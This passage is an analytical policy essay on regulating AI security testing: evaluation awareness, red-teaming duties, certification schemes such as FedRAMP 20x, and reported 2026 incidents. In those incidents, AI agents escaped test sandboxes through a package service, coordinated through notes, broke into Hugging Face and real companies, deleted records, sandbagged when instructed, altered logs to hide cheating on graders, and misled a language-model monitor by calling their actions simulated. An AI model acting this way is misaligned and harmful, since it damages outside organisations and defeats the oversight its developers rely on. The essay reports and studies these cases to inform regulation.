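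A model's unprompted remarks are also becoming a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent. A regulator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

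Researchers hope to use a model's internal activity instead to detect when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading this activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Establishing whether a model has recognised a particular test is harder. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the recognition in its written reasoning. None of the three families of detection methods they tested reliably predicted the symbol.

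The effect on behaviour is less certain. *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but obvious hazards could also have made it both suspicious and careful. In another episode, a model reasoned that the correct behaviour in a test might be to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted the task done, and went ahead. Donnelly and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested barely changed models' answers.

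A model that recognizes a test could look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network that seemed to have been connected to the internet by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behavior. If Astra attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, the 60 runs overstate the danger.

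Good test results are much weaker evidence when a model often recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Given that rate and only three days of testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model either way.

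Most of this research concerns whether a model will misbehave, but it is also relevant to both kinds of security test. An assistant that recognises a planted instruction as part of an exercise may resist it better than it would resist a real one. In a capability test, a model could deliberately underperform and appear harmless. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, though this does not show that it would do so unprompted. A law can require realistic test conditions and a report of any signs that the model recognised the test, but no existing method would let an inspector certify that it had not.

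### Is "red-teaming" precise enough for a legal duty?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, defined AI red-teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The rest of the definition describes what red teams often do, such as working with the developer in a controlled environment, but requires none of it. The definition therefore permits very different amounts of work, as does the testing requirement in ETSI EN 304 223.

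Critics think the problem lies in the practice as much as in the wording. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the exercises. The exercises differed in what attacker they assumed, if they specified one, what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened afterwards. The paper warned that offering red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) called the boundaries of red-teaming "fuzzy" because its practices were still forming, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeated the complaint about missing criteria.

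A legal duty can be useful even if its terms are vague. Courts regularly apply terms such as "reasonable care", but they have many past cases to compare and an accident to examine. A regulator has little to compare when it receives two red-team reports that assume different attackers and count successes differently, and it may never learn which system an intruder could have entered.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes a bank of questions to guide each exercise on points where practice varies. A legislature could turn such questions into minimum reporting requirements. The developer would state which version it tested and with which safeguards, who the attackers were, what they knew and how long they had. It would report the number of attempts and successes in each scenario, the rule for counting a success and the results of any reruns. It would also report whether the model had been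 trained on similar attacks, whether it showed signs of recognising the test, and what the developer changed as a result of the exercise. The developer would send working attacks only to the regulator, because publishing them would help criminals.

Some developers already publish part of this. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach was 17.8 per cent at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the latter figure was 57.1 per cent. If a law required only a single attack success rate, Anthropic could have reported the zero from the coding environment.

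### Which parts of the method a law can settle

A fixed list of attacks works best in law as a minimum. If a system fails against well-known attacks, it has a problem its developer should have found, and an inspector can establish this cheaply. But the law should not treat a pass as proof of security. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, which shows that a system can score well on known attacks and still be insecure.

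A law can set the conditions for open red-teaming and leave the choice of attacks to the testers. It can require that testers know how the defences work, have a minimum amount of time, design new attacks for the system they are testing and measure those attacks on tasks they did not practise on. It can also require enough attempts to support the developer's claims. For example, to claim that a given set of attacks succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

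A legal pass mark for adaptive attacks is much harder to justify. The score depends on the attackers' skill, so a developer that chose its own red team could improve its chances by hiring a worse one. A regulator could avoid this by sending the same attackers against every system, but the mark would become harder to meet each year as the attackers learned, even if the systems stayed the same.

Limits on what a system can do suit a firm rule better. If an agent reads messages from strangers, a law could require software outside the model to block its money transfers until a person approves them. A penetration tester can try to bypass that block, report whether it held, and retest it after a repair. The developer would still have to red-team the model, but one successful hidden instruction would no longer be enough to take money from an account.

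## What does a certificate show once the system has changed, and can monitoring fill the gap?

When a penetration tester confirms that an AI agent cannot get past its payment block, the result applies only to the version tested. If the developer replaces the model a month later, the result describes a system that nobody uses any more. Certificates have the same weakness, and buyers and regulators often rely on them for a year or more.

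### Certifying a product or an organisation

Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT products such as firewalls and smart cards, certifies one version of a product in a specified configuration. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should withstand and the functions that counter them. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. A manufacturer can therefore earn a certificate for withstanding only a few threats, and buyers have to read the security target to learn which ones. The authority can extend the certificate to a new version if the changes are minor, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

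FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and sign data. A laboratory tests the module, and NIST reviews the report. A validated module normally stays on the active list for five years. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext", according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020).

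ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter annual audit. A new version of the organisation's model doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the auditor never certified the model. For the same reason, a customer can't learn from the certificate whether hidden text would manipulate that model.

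### A long queue and a dilemma over patches

NIST (2026) admits that FIPS 140 reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. NIST began accepting submissions under the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. By early 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a certification consultancy. NIST responded to the backlog with interim certificates, which last two years and rest on a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024).

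In a conference talk, Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and seven validations in August and September. The programme aimed to eliminate its queue by mid-2026, but sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) still lists 244 modules in process on 24 July 2026. Some of those modules were already under review, so the total doesn't show how long each had waited. The market-research firm ABI Research, in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, estimates that the wait before review is close to two years and that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months. The two estimates are consistent only if the whole process takes close to the upper end of that range.

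Patches create a second problem because, as NIST explains, they can change a module or the environment it runs in and so invalidate the configuration that the laboratory tested. To keep its validated status, an agency may therefore have to delay patching a vulnerability that attackers know about.

In a January 2025 policy, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, generally preferred a patched cryptographic module without validation to a validated one with known vulnerabilities (FedRAMP, 2025). It reasoned that many updates do not change the tested cryptographic functions. Providers that relied on such updates had to submit major new versions for validation within six months of release. The current rule, FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), accepts updates to a validated module on the same terms as the module itself, but does not accept any new algorithms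 they add.

### Eight updates during one certificate

Suppose an assessor certifies the recruitment company's CV-reading assistant for one year, and the supplier updates it every six weeks. The supplier would release eight updates during that year, and the version the assessor examined would be in use for the first six weeks, about 12 per cent of the year. If certification took as long as ABI Research estimates for FIPS 140, the supplier would have released between 13 and 21 updates before the assessor issued the certificate.

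Most updates probably do no harm. If each has a probability q of introducing a serious weakness, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the eight does so is

1 − (1 − q)^8

The result is 15 per cent when q is 2 per cent, and 34 per cent when q is 5 per cent. Both values of q are invented, and a real supplier's rate would depend on how well it tests its own updates. The formula also leaves out new attacks, which can make a system insecure even if the supplier changes nothing.

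Repeating the whole examination after every update would solve the first problem, but the supplier would pay for nine examinations instead of one. Re-examining only the updates that could affect security would cost less, but someone would have to decide which updates those are.

### Faults that certifiers miss

Evidence from the payment-card industry suggests that assessors don't always find every serious weakness at the start, though the example assumes they do. The card brands' Data Security Standard applies to every business that handles card data. Most online shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly remote scan. Only merchants with more than a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

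Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They ordered scans from six commercial services, four of them approved by the industry's standards council. After each scan they fixed only what the service told them to fix, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

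All six services certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and certified the shop with seven remaining. The worst, which the council had not approved, found seven and certified it with 25 remaining. Among the approved services, between seven and 18 flaws remained. None of the six found the SQL injection flaws in the login pages, although programmers have known how to prevent that attack for decades. Some services detected a flaw that should have meant automatic failure but certified the shop anyway.

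Rahaman and colleagues then scanned 1,203 real shops and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They ran only 17 checks, to avoid disrupting live businesses, so a fuller test would probably have found more. The survey can't show whether a certifier missed a flaw or the shop introduced it after passing. The earlier test with planted flaws does show what certifiers missed, because Rahaman and colleagues controlled every change to the test shop. The study did not examine on-site audits, which look at more than a scanner can. But the retailer Target had been marked compliant before the 2013 breach that exposed 40 million cards.

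Evidence from the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is more encouraging. The scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* notes that certificates need renewing every year. In a speech the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister reported that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely than others to claim on their insurance.

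The difference is large, but some of it may reflect which organisations apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. Firms that volunteer for a security scheme were probably more careful already. Suppose careful firms make one claim per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make 20, whether or not they hold a certificate. If every certified firm were careful and three-fifths of the others were careless, certified firms would claim 92 per cent less often even though the scheme had no effect on claims.

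That is an extreme case, and basic protections stop common attacks. Comparing the same firms before and after certification would give a better estimate. Even if the scheme succeeds, for AI that would support certifying basic precautions that work against many attackers, which is easier than certifying that a model resists manipulation.

### How the law treats a changed system

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change that the provider foresaw or planned in its original assessment is not substantial. Any other change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had assessed the system.

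Article 43 adds that changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider of a CV assistant could document its plan to retrain the system on new job descriptions every six weeks and its method for checking each version. It could then make those updates without a new assessment. If it replaced the underlying model with another company's without having planned for this, it would probably need to reassess the system, because the new model might resist hidden instructions less well.

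The provider makes this judgment first, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems it also carries out the assessment. A provider that wants to avoid a new assessment has reason to describe its planned changes broadly. The definition also requires a change to the system, so a newly published attack that defeats an unchanged assistant does not trigger a new assessment, even though the old one no longer describes the risk. The Act covers this case by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and correct those that no longer comply.

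The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews planned changes to AI medical devices before they happen. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks.

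For example, the manufacturer of a device that marks possible tumours on lung scans might plan to retrain it for new makes of scanner, and commit to testing every new version on images kept out of training, with a minimum detection rate. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that fits the plan's description and passes the test. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails the test or is meant to detect a different disease. The FDA also generally doesn't require a new application for software changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, which avoids the dilemma that FIPS 140 creates.

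A plan of this kind sets the test in advance without specifying the version to be tested, which suits a product that changes every six weeks. It is harder to apply to security than to the accuracy of a tumour detector, because attackers adapt to defences. A change plan for security would therefore have to commit the developer to finding new attacks for each version, as well as rerunning the old ones.

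### What an operator can monitor

Continuous monitoring is designed for systems that will change. Software could check every hour that the CV assistant still has no permission to send email or open other applicants' files. It could also rerun a saved set of attacks after each update, record what the assistant does in ordinary use, and flag actions that its task did not require.

The operator must also decide in advance which events require the red team to retest the system, such as a new model, a published attack or a rise in the attack success rate. A trigger based on the success rate can raise false alarms and miss real changes. Suppose 1 per cent of 500 saved attacks normally succeed, an average of five per run, and the operator retests after ten or more successes. Chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3 per cent of runs, so the probability of at least one false alarm over eight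 updates, with one run each, would be just over 20 per cent. If the true rate doubled to 2 per cent, a single run would raise the alarm only slightly more than half the time. A lower trigger would catch more real changes but cause more unnecessary retests. A larger set of attacks would make both false alarms and missed changes less likely.

Outsiders can supply evidence that the operator's own software does not. Under a vulnerability disclosure programme, the operator publishes an address for reports and promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Finders normally give the operator time to fix a flaw before they publish it. A bug bounty also pays for reports, which attracts people who would otherwise spend their time elsewhere. Both work well for ordinary software flaws, which the operator can reproduce and fix, but less well for prompt injection, which it often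 cannot reliably reproduce or fix. The operator also decides what the programme covers, and a bounty that excludes manipulation of the model will attract few reports of it.

### FedRAMP 20x, a certificate that depends on monitoring

The US government is trying to base cloud approval on this kind of evidence. Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older route, providers wrote long descriptions of their controls, and FedRAMP itself describes the result as a "point-in-time assessment" based mainly on paperwork. Rev5 included "continuous monitoring", but FedRAMP later criticised this as little more than periodic vulnerability scanning, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

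The older route was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that at one point nearly 90 services were waiting, while the programme planned to complete 50 authorisations that year. Significant changes also needed approval, and a few overburdened agency teams delayed new features across the government.

FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in April 2025, replaces most of the written descriptions with Key Security Indicators, security outcomes that a provider demonstrates largely through automated checks. The mid-level certificate, Class C, requires at least two automated methods for each indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). From January 2027, an independent assessor must also review every indicator at least once a year. The certificate has no fixed expiry date and lasts as long as the provider complies.

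FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets how often the checks must happen. Providers must follow it from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. The table gives the main intervals for each class, from the entry level to services whose failure would do the most damage. The repair times are for the worst vulnerabilities, those that an attacker can reach from the internet and is likely to exploit.

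| Class | Check that automated components work as intended | Search for vulnerabilities in components likely to change | Repair the worst vulnerabilities, or reduce their impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (entry level) | Monthly, recommended | Every 3 months | Within 4 days |
| B (formerly low) | Every 7 days, required | Monthly | Within 4 days |
| C (formerly moderate) | Every 3 days, required | Every 14 days | Within 2 days |
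| D (formerly high) | Not yet set for 20x | Every 7 days | Within 12 hours |

Everything in the last two columns is a recommendation, although the figures make it look prescriptive. Providers must detect vulnerabilities by "appropriate techniques", and the rule lists scanning, penetration testing, disclosure programmes and bug bounties as examples without requiring any particular one.

FedRAMP has also changed its rules for updates. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by effect and automatically requires a new assessment only for a move to a different class. Providers do not have to report routine changes. An earlier version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, gave them ten business days to report a completed adjustment to an existing component and advised them to involve an outside assessor in larger, "transformative" changes. A FedRAMP draft from 2025 excluded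 vulnerability repairs from the definition of a significant change, so a provider would not have to choose between patching and keeping its certificate. Replacing the model inside an AI product would probably count as transformative, so the provider could do it without a new certificate.

### Results so far

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot received 26 complete submissions, 13 of which FedRAMP had reviewed when the pilot ended in September 2025. The second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reports that its participants liked the freedom and speed, but that assessors were unsure how deep their testing should go. Automated evidence did not remove this uncertainty, which also affects AI red-teaming.

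The full FedRAMP 20x scheme opened in August 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November it had produced seven Class A certificates and one Class C certificate, for the AI search company Perplexity. More than a dozen other products, including ChatGPT, held Class C certificates from the pilot, and nearly 100 had begun the process. These figures show demand and some gain in speed, but not whether 20x services suffer fewer break-ins than services approved under the older route. FedRAMP said it lacked data even on how widely agencies used the pilot products.

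The certificates also cover only part of what a buyer of AI might want to know. FedRAMP designed the indicators for cloud services in general, and they deal with things like access, configuration, logging and recovery. Perplexity's certificate gives an agency some assurance that the company runs its servers properly, but much less that hidden instructions in a web page won't mislead the model.

A simpler exercise gives the best evidence that repeated checks find problems that certificates miss. In 2025, urgent messages about a government security directive failed to reach cloud providers because the providers had neglected their inboxes. FedRAMP then began sending every certified service a test message each quarter. FedRAMP (2026) announced that 652 services answered in July 2026 and ten did not, despite several reminders, although all ten had passed an assessment at some point. It named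 the ten and gave them about two weeks to submit a plan or lose their certificates.

### What monitoring misses

Software that reruns saved attacks can't find new ones. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks, and a monitor using the fixed set would have reported those defences as effective. Recording the system's behaviour helps only if a successful attack looks unusual. If a hidden sentence in a CV makes an assistant recommend an unsuitable applicant, the recommendation looks ordinary in the log. New York's 2017 cybersecurity rule let financial firms use continuous monitoring instead of periodic penetration tests, but for an AI system that would remove the testers most likely to invent new attacks.

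Monitoring also detects many problems only after they have begun to do harm. If a company checks its system every three days, a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for a day and a half on average. An assistant that reads 400 CVs a day would process 600 in that time, and the repair might take two more days. The company can reconsider rejected applicants, but it can't recover personal data or model weights that a thief has copied. The problem is harder to manage when a model has offensive capabilities. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for customers who use it to attack others and close their accounts. It can do neither with an open model, so it has to test for these capabilities before release.

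Finally, the company being monitored usually chooses or interprets the signals. Under FedRAMP's rules, the provider estimates how serious a vulnerability is and how likely attackers are to exploit it. If the provider judges that attackers are unlikely to exploit a Class C vulnerability of the most damaging kind, the recommended repair time rises from two days to 16. Reckless or deliberate misjudgments count against the provider's certificate, according to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), but an honest mistake causes the same delay, and the regulator may learn of either only after a break-in. An AI developer could similarly report how often its filters block known jailbreaks and never measure how often its agents leak data. A regulator can reduce this problem by sending unannounced probes, as FedRAMP does with its test messages, though a realistic attack on an AI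 agent takes far more skill to prepare than an email.

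## What happened when AI developers designed their own security tests?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other companies' real systems during security tests. No law specified how to seal off such a test, so developers decided for themselves or relied on a contractor. This was the closest thing AI security testing has had to a trial of flexible regulation, though nobody planned it as one.

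### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to see the full extent of what its models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet connection. They installed software through an internal service that fetched packages from outside, and they escaped the sandbox through this service.

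According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in training in May, when agents started leaving each other notes on the service. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

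A day later, the agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. They were looking for answers to the exercises and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its working systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, after a separate alert, and said so publicly on 21 July.

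Many of the exercises may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed in their notes came from that group.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May.

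### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

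In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found records that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then the company had scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside cyber testing, and found no other case as serious.

All four cases had the same cause. A contractor, Irregular, had built exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Its instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack, which a human penetration tester would have agreed in writing before starting.

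| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, the model attacked the real one, downloaded user data and deleted records. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in about an hour, then entered a security company's database. |
| Internal research model | It broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. |
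| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. |

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own behavior. In September it said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Anthropic had given its July explanation in a letter to Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company later walked the letter back, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed it could have been handled better. Anthropic's first self-assessment was too generous, though the company published the correction itself about six weeks later.

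### Meta, Google and a government tester

Meta and Google also confirmed incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Whether an isolation rule would have stopped these incidents depends on how each test network was connected.

A government tester had the same problem. On 4 August, AISI reported on a test in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This time, AISI had left internet access on deliberately, as it normally did in cyber tests until then, rather than through a misconfiguration.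 Having a capable outsider run the test therefore did not guarantee containment.

### Would a fixed rule have prevented them?

Suppose a law had required developers to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each test, to have someone who hadn't built the set-up check it, and to stop the test immediately if a model acted outside the machines assigned to it.

The first requirement would almost certainly have been enough in Anthropic's four cases. Someone could have tried to open an outside web page from the test machine and found the fault in minutes. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Inspecting records afterwards would have been a poor substitute. The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing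 any of them.

The second requirement needs careful wording. Irregular was a separate company, so its involvement would have satisfied a law that only required an independent party, but it did not prevent the misunderstanding. A law that specified who must try the connection and required a record of the result would have been harder to satisfy by accident.

OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed a simple connection test on 7 July, because its direct route to the internet was closed. A stricter rule could have also banned indirect routes, such as a shared service that fetches packages. OpenAI now bans these routes for high-risk work, but legislators probably would not have thought to ban them before the incident.

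A stop condition would have done more, because it would have ended the ExploitGym run on 27 June, 11 days before agents reached the internet in July and two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. But it would also have needed a condition for restarting. OpenAI halted its cyber tests in early July, and the agents found another way out within a day or so of the restart. At that time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how the agents had been using their notes to cooperate. A rule could have required OpenAI to explain the first escape, including the agents' use of notes, before restarting the tests.

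OpenAI has since written much the same rule for itself. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there was time to intervene, but a stop condition works only if its alarm detects the problem. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when tested on the Mythos 5 records. The model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor, which is also a language model, accepted this. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. An alarm based on network traffic would avoid this weakness, because a traffic log records a connection to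 an outside address regardless of what the model writes.

Clearer instructions would have been the easiest precaution. In AISI's exercises with GPT-6 Astra, attacks on outside targets almost disappeared once the instructions clearly ruled out the internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, until that evidence became unambiguous. A written scope would probably have prevented some of these incidents, but it should not replace a closed internet connection.

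The AISI case complicates the argument for detailed rules. A ban on internet access would have prevented the incident, but a legislator looking for a method to copy into law in spring 2026 might well have chosen AISI's, and would then have made internet access part of the standard test.

### A duty of care already applied

Developers were still subject to existing laws. Under American negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care can owe damages for harm it should have foreseen, although many courts limit claims for purely financial loss, the usual loss when someone steals data. Developers also had to comply with the general ban on unfair practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

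These duties did not prevent the incidents. A general duty works by making a company think ahead about what could go wrong, but Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was closed. The duty would still matter if one of the organisations sued. Its lawyers could argue that checking the connection would have cost almost nothing, and quote Anthropic's statement that validating the connections before the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

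The strength of such a claim would depend on what each company could have known at the time. Anyone who tells a capable model to hack its way to a target can foresee that an open connection puts real systems at risk, which is why developers isolate these tests. Giving a fictional target a real company's name was also an avoidable mistake, since internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for this kind of use. Anthropic had also already described milder forms of reckless behaviour in its models.

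Before May, OpenAI had less reason than it did later to expect agents in separate runs to cooperate through a package service. By the end of June, agents had reached the internet through that service and later taken control of it, and different parts of the company knew some of this. OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It could not have known about the flaw that the agents used on 8 July, but after two escapes it could have taken reasonable care without knowing the third route.

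Only the investigations revealed that Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Its checks before release therefore gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The investigations also revealed that Anthropic had not been closely tracking how often its models explained away inconvenient evidence.

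### Which incidents had to be reported?

Probably none of Anthropic's cases would count as critical safety incidents under California's SB 53. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion. The only other category that might apply covers models that deceive their developers, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases. OpenAI's case could be argued either way. Its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide that they had cheated, but they were mostly trying to fool automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

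The EU's Code of Practice, which Meta did not sign, goes further. It expects signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be such a breach. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. That probably rules out the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps the Claude models, which Anthropic was testing before release. The duty to report the attack might therefore depend on the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to some partners. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August.

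Data breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. European law, for example, generally gives it 72 hours to report a breach that puts people at risk, counted from when it learns of the breach. The organisations that Claude entered had not noticed, so they could not report anything until Anthropic told them. For the earliest of the three July cases, that meant a delay of about three months.

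Both companies therefore published far more than the law clearly required. They deserve credit for this, but it also means the public learned of the incidents largely because the developers chose to disclose them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

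Anthropic let METR read the internal version of its Risk Report and comment on the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement will become less reassuring as the models improve.

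They were much more critical of the argument itself, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism of a self-assessment, because a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would have produced it even if the risk were higher.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public version was true, an outsider who read only that version would have formed too favourable a view.

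Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR had much wider access for its next two reviews, on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state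 its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

### What the disclosed cases leave unknown

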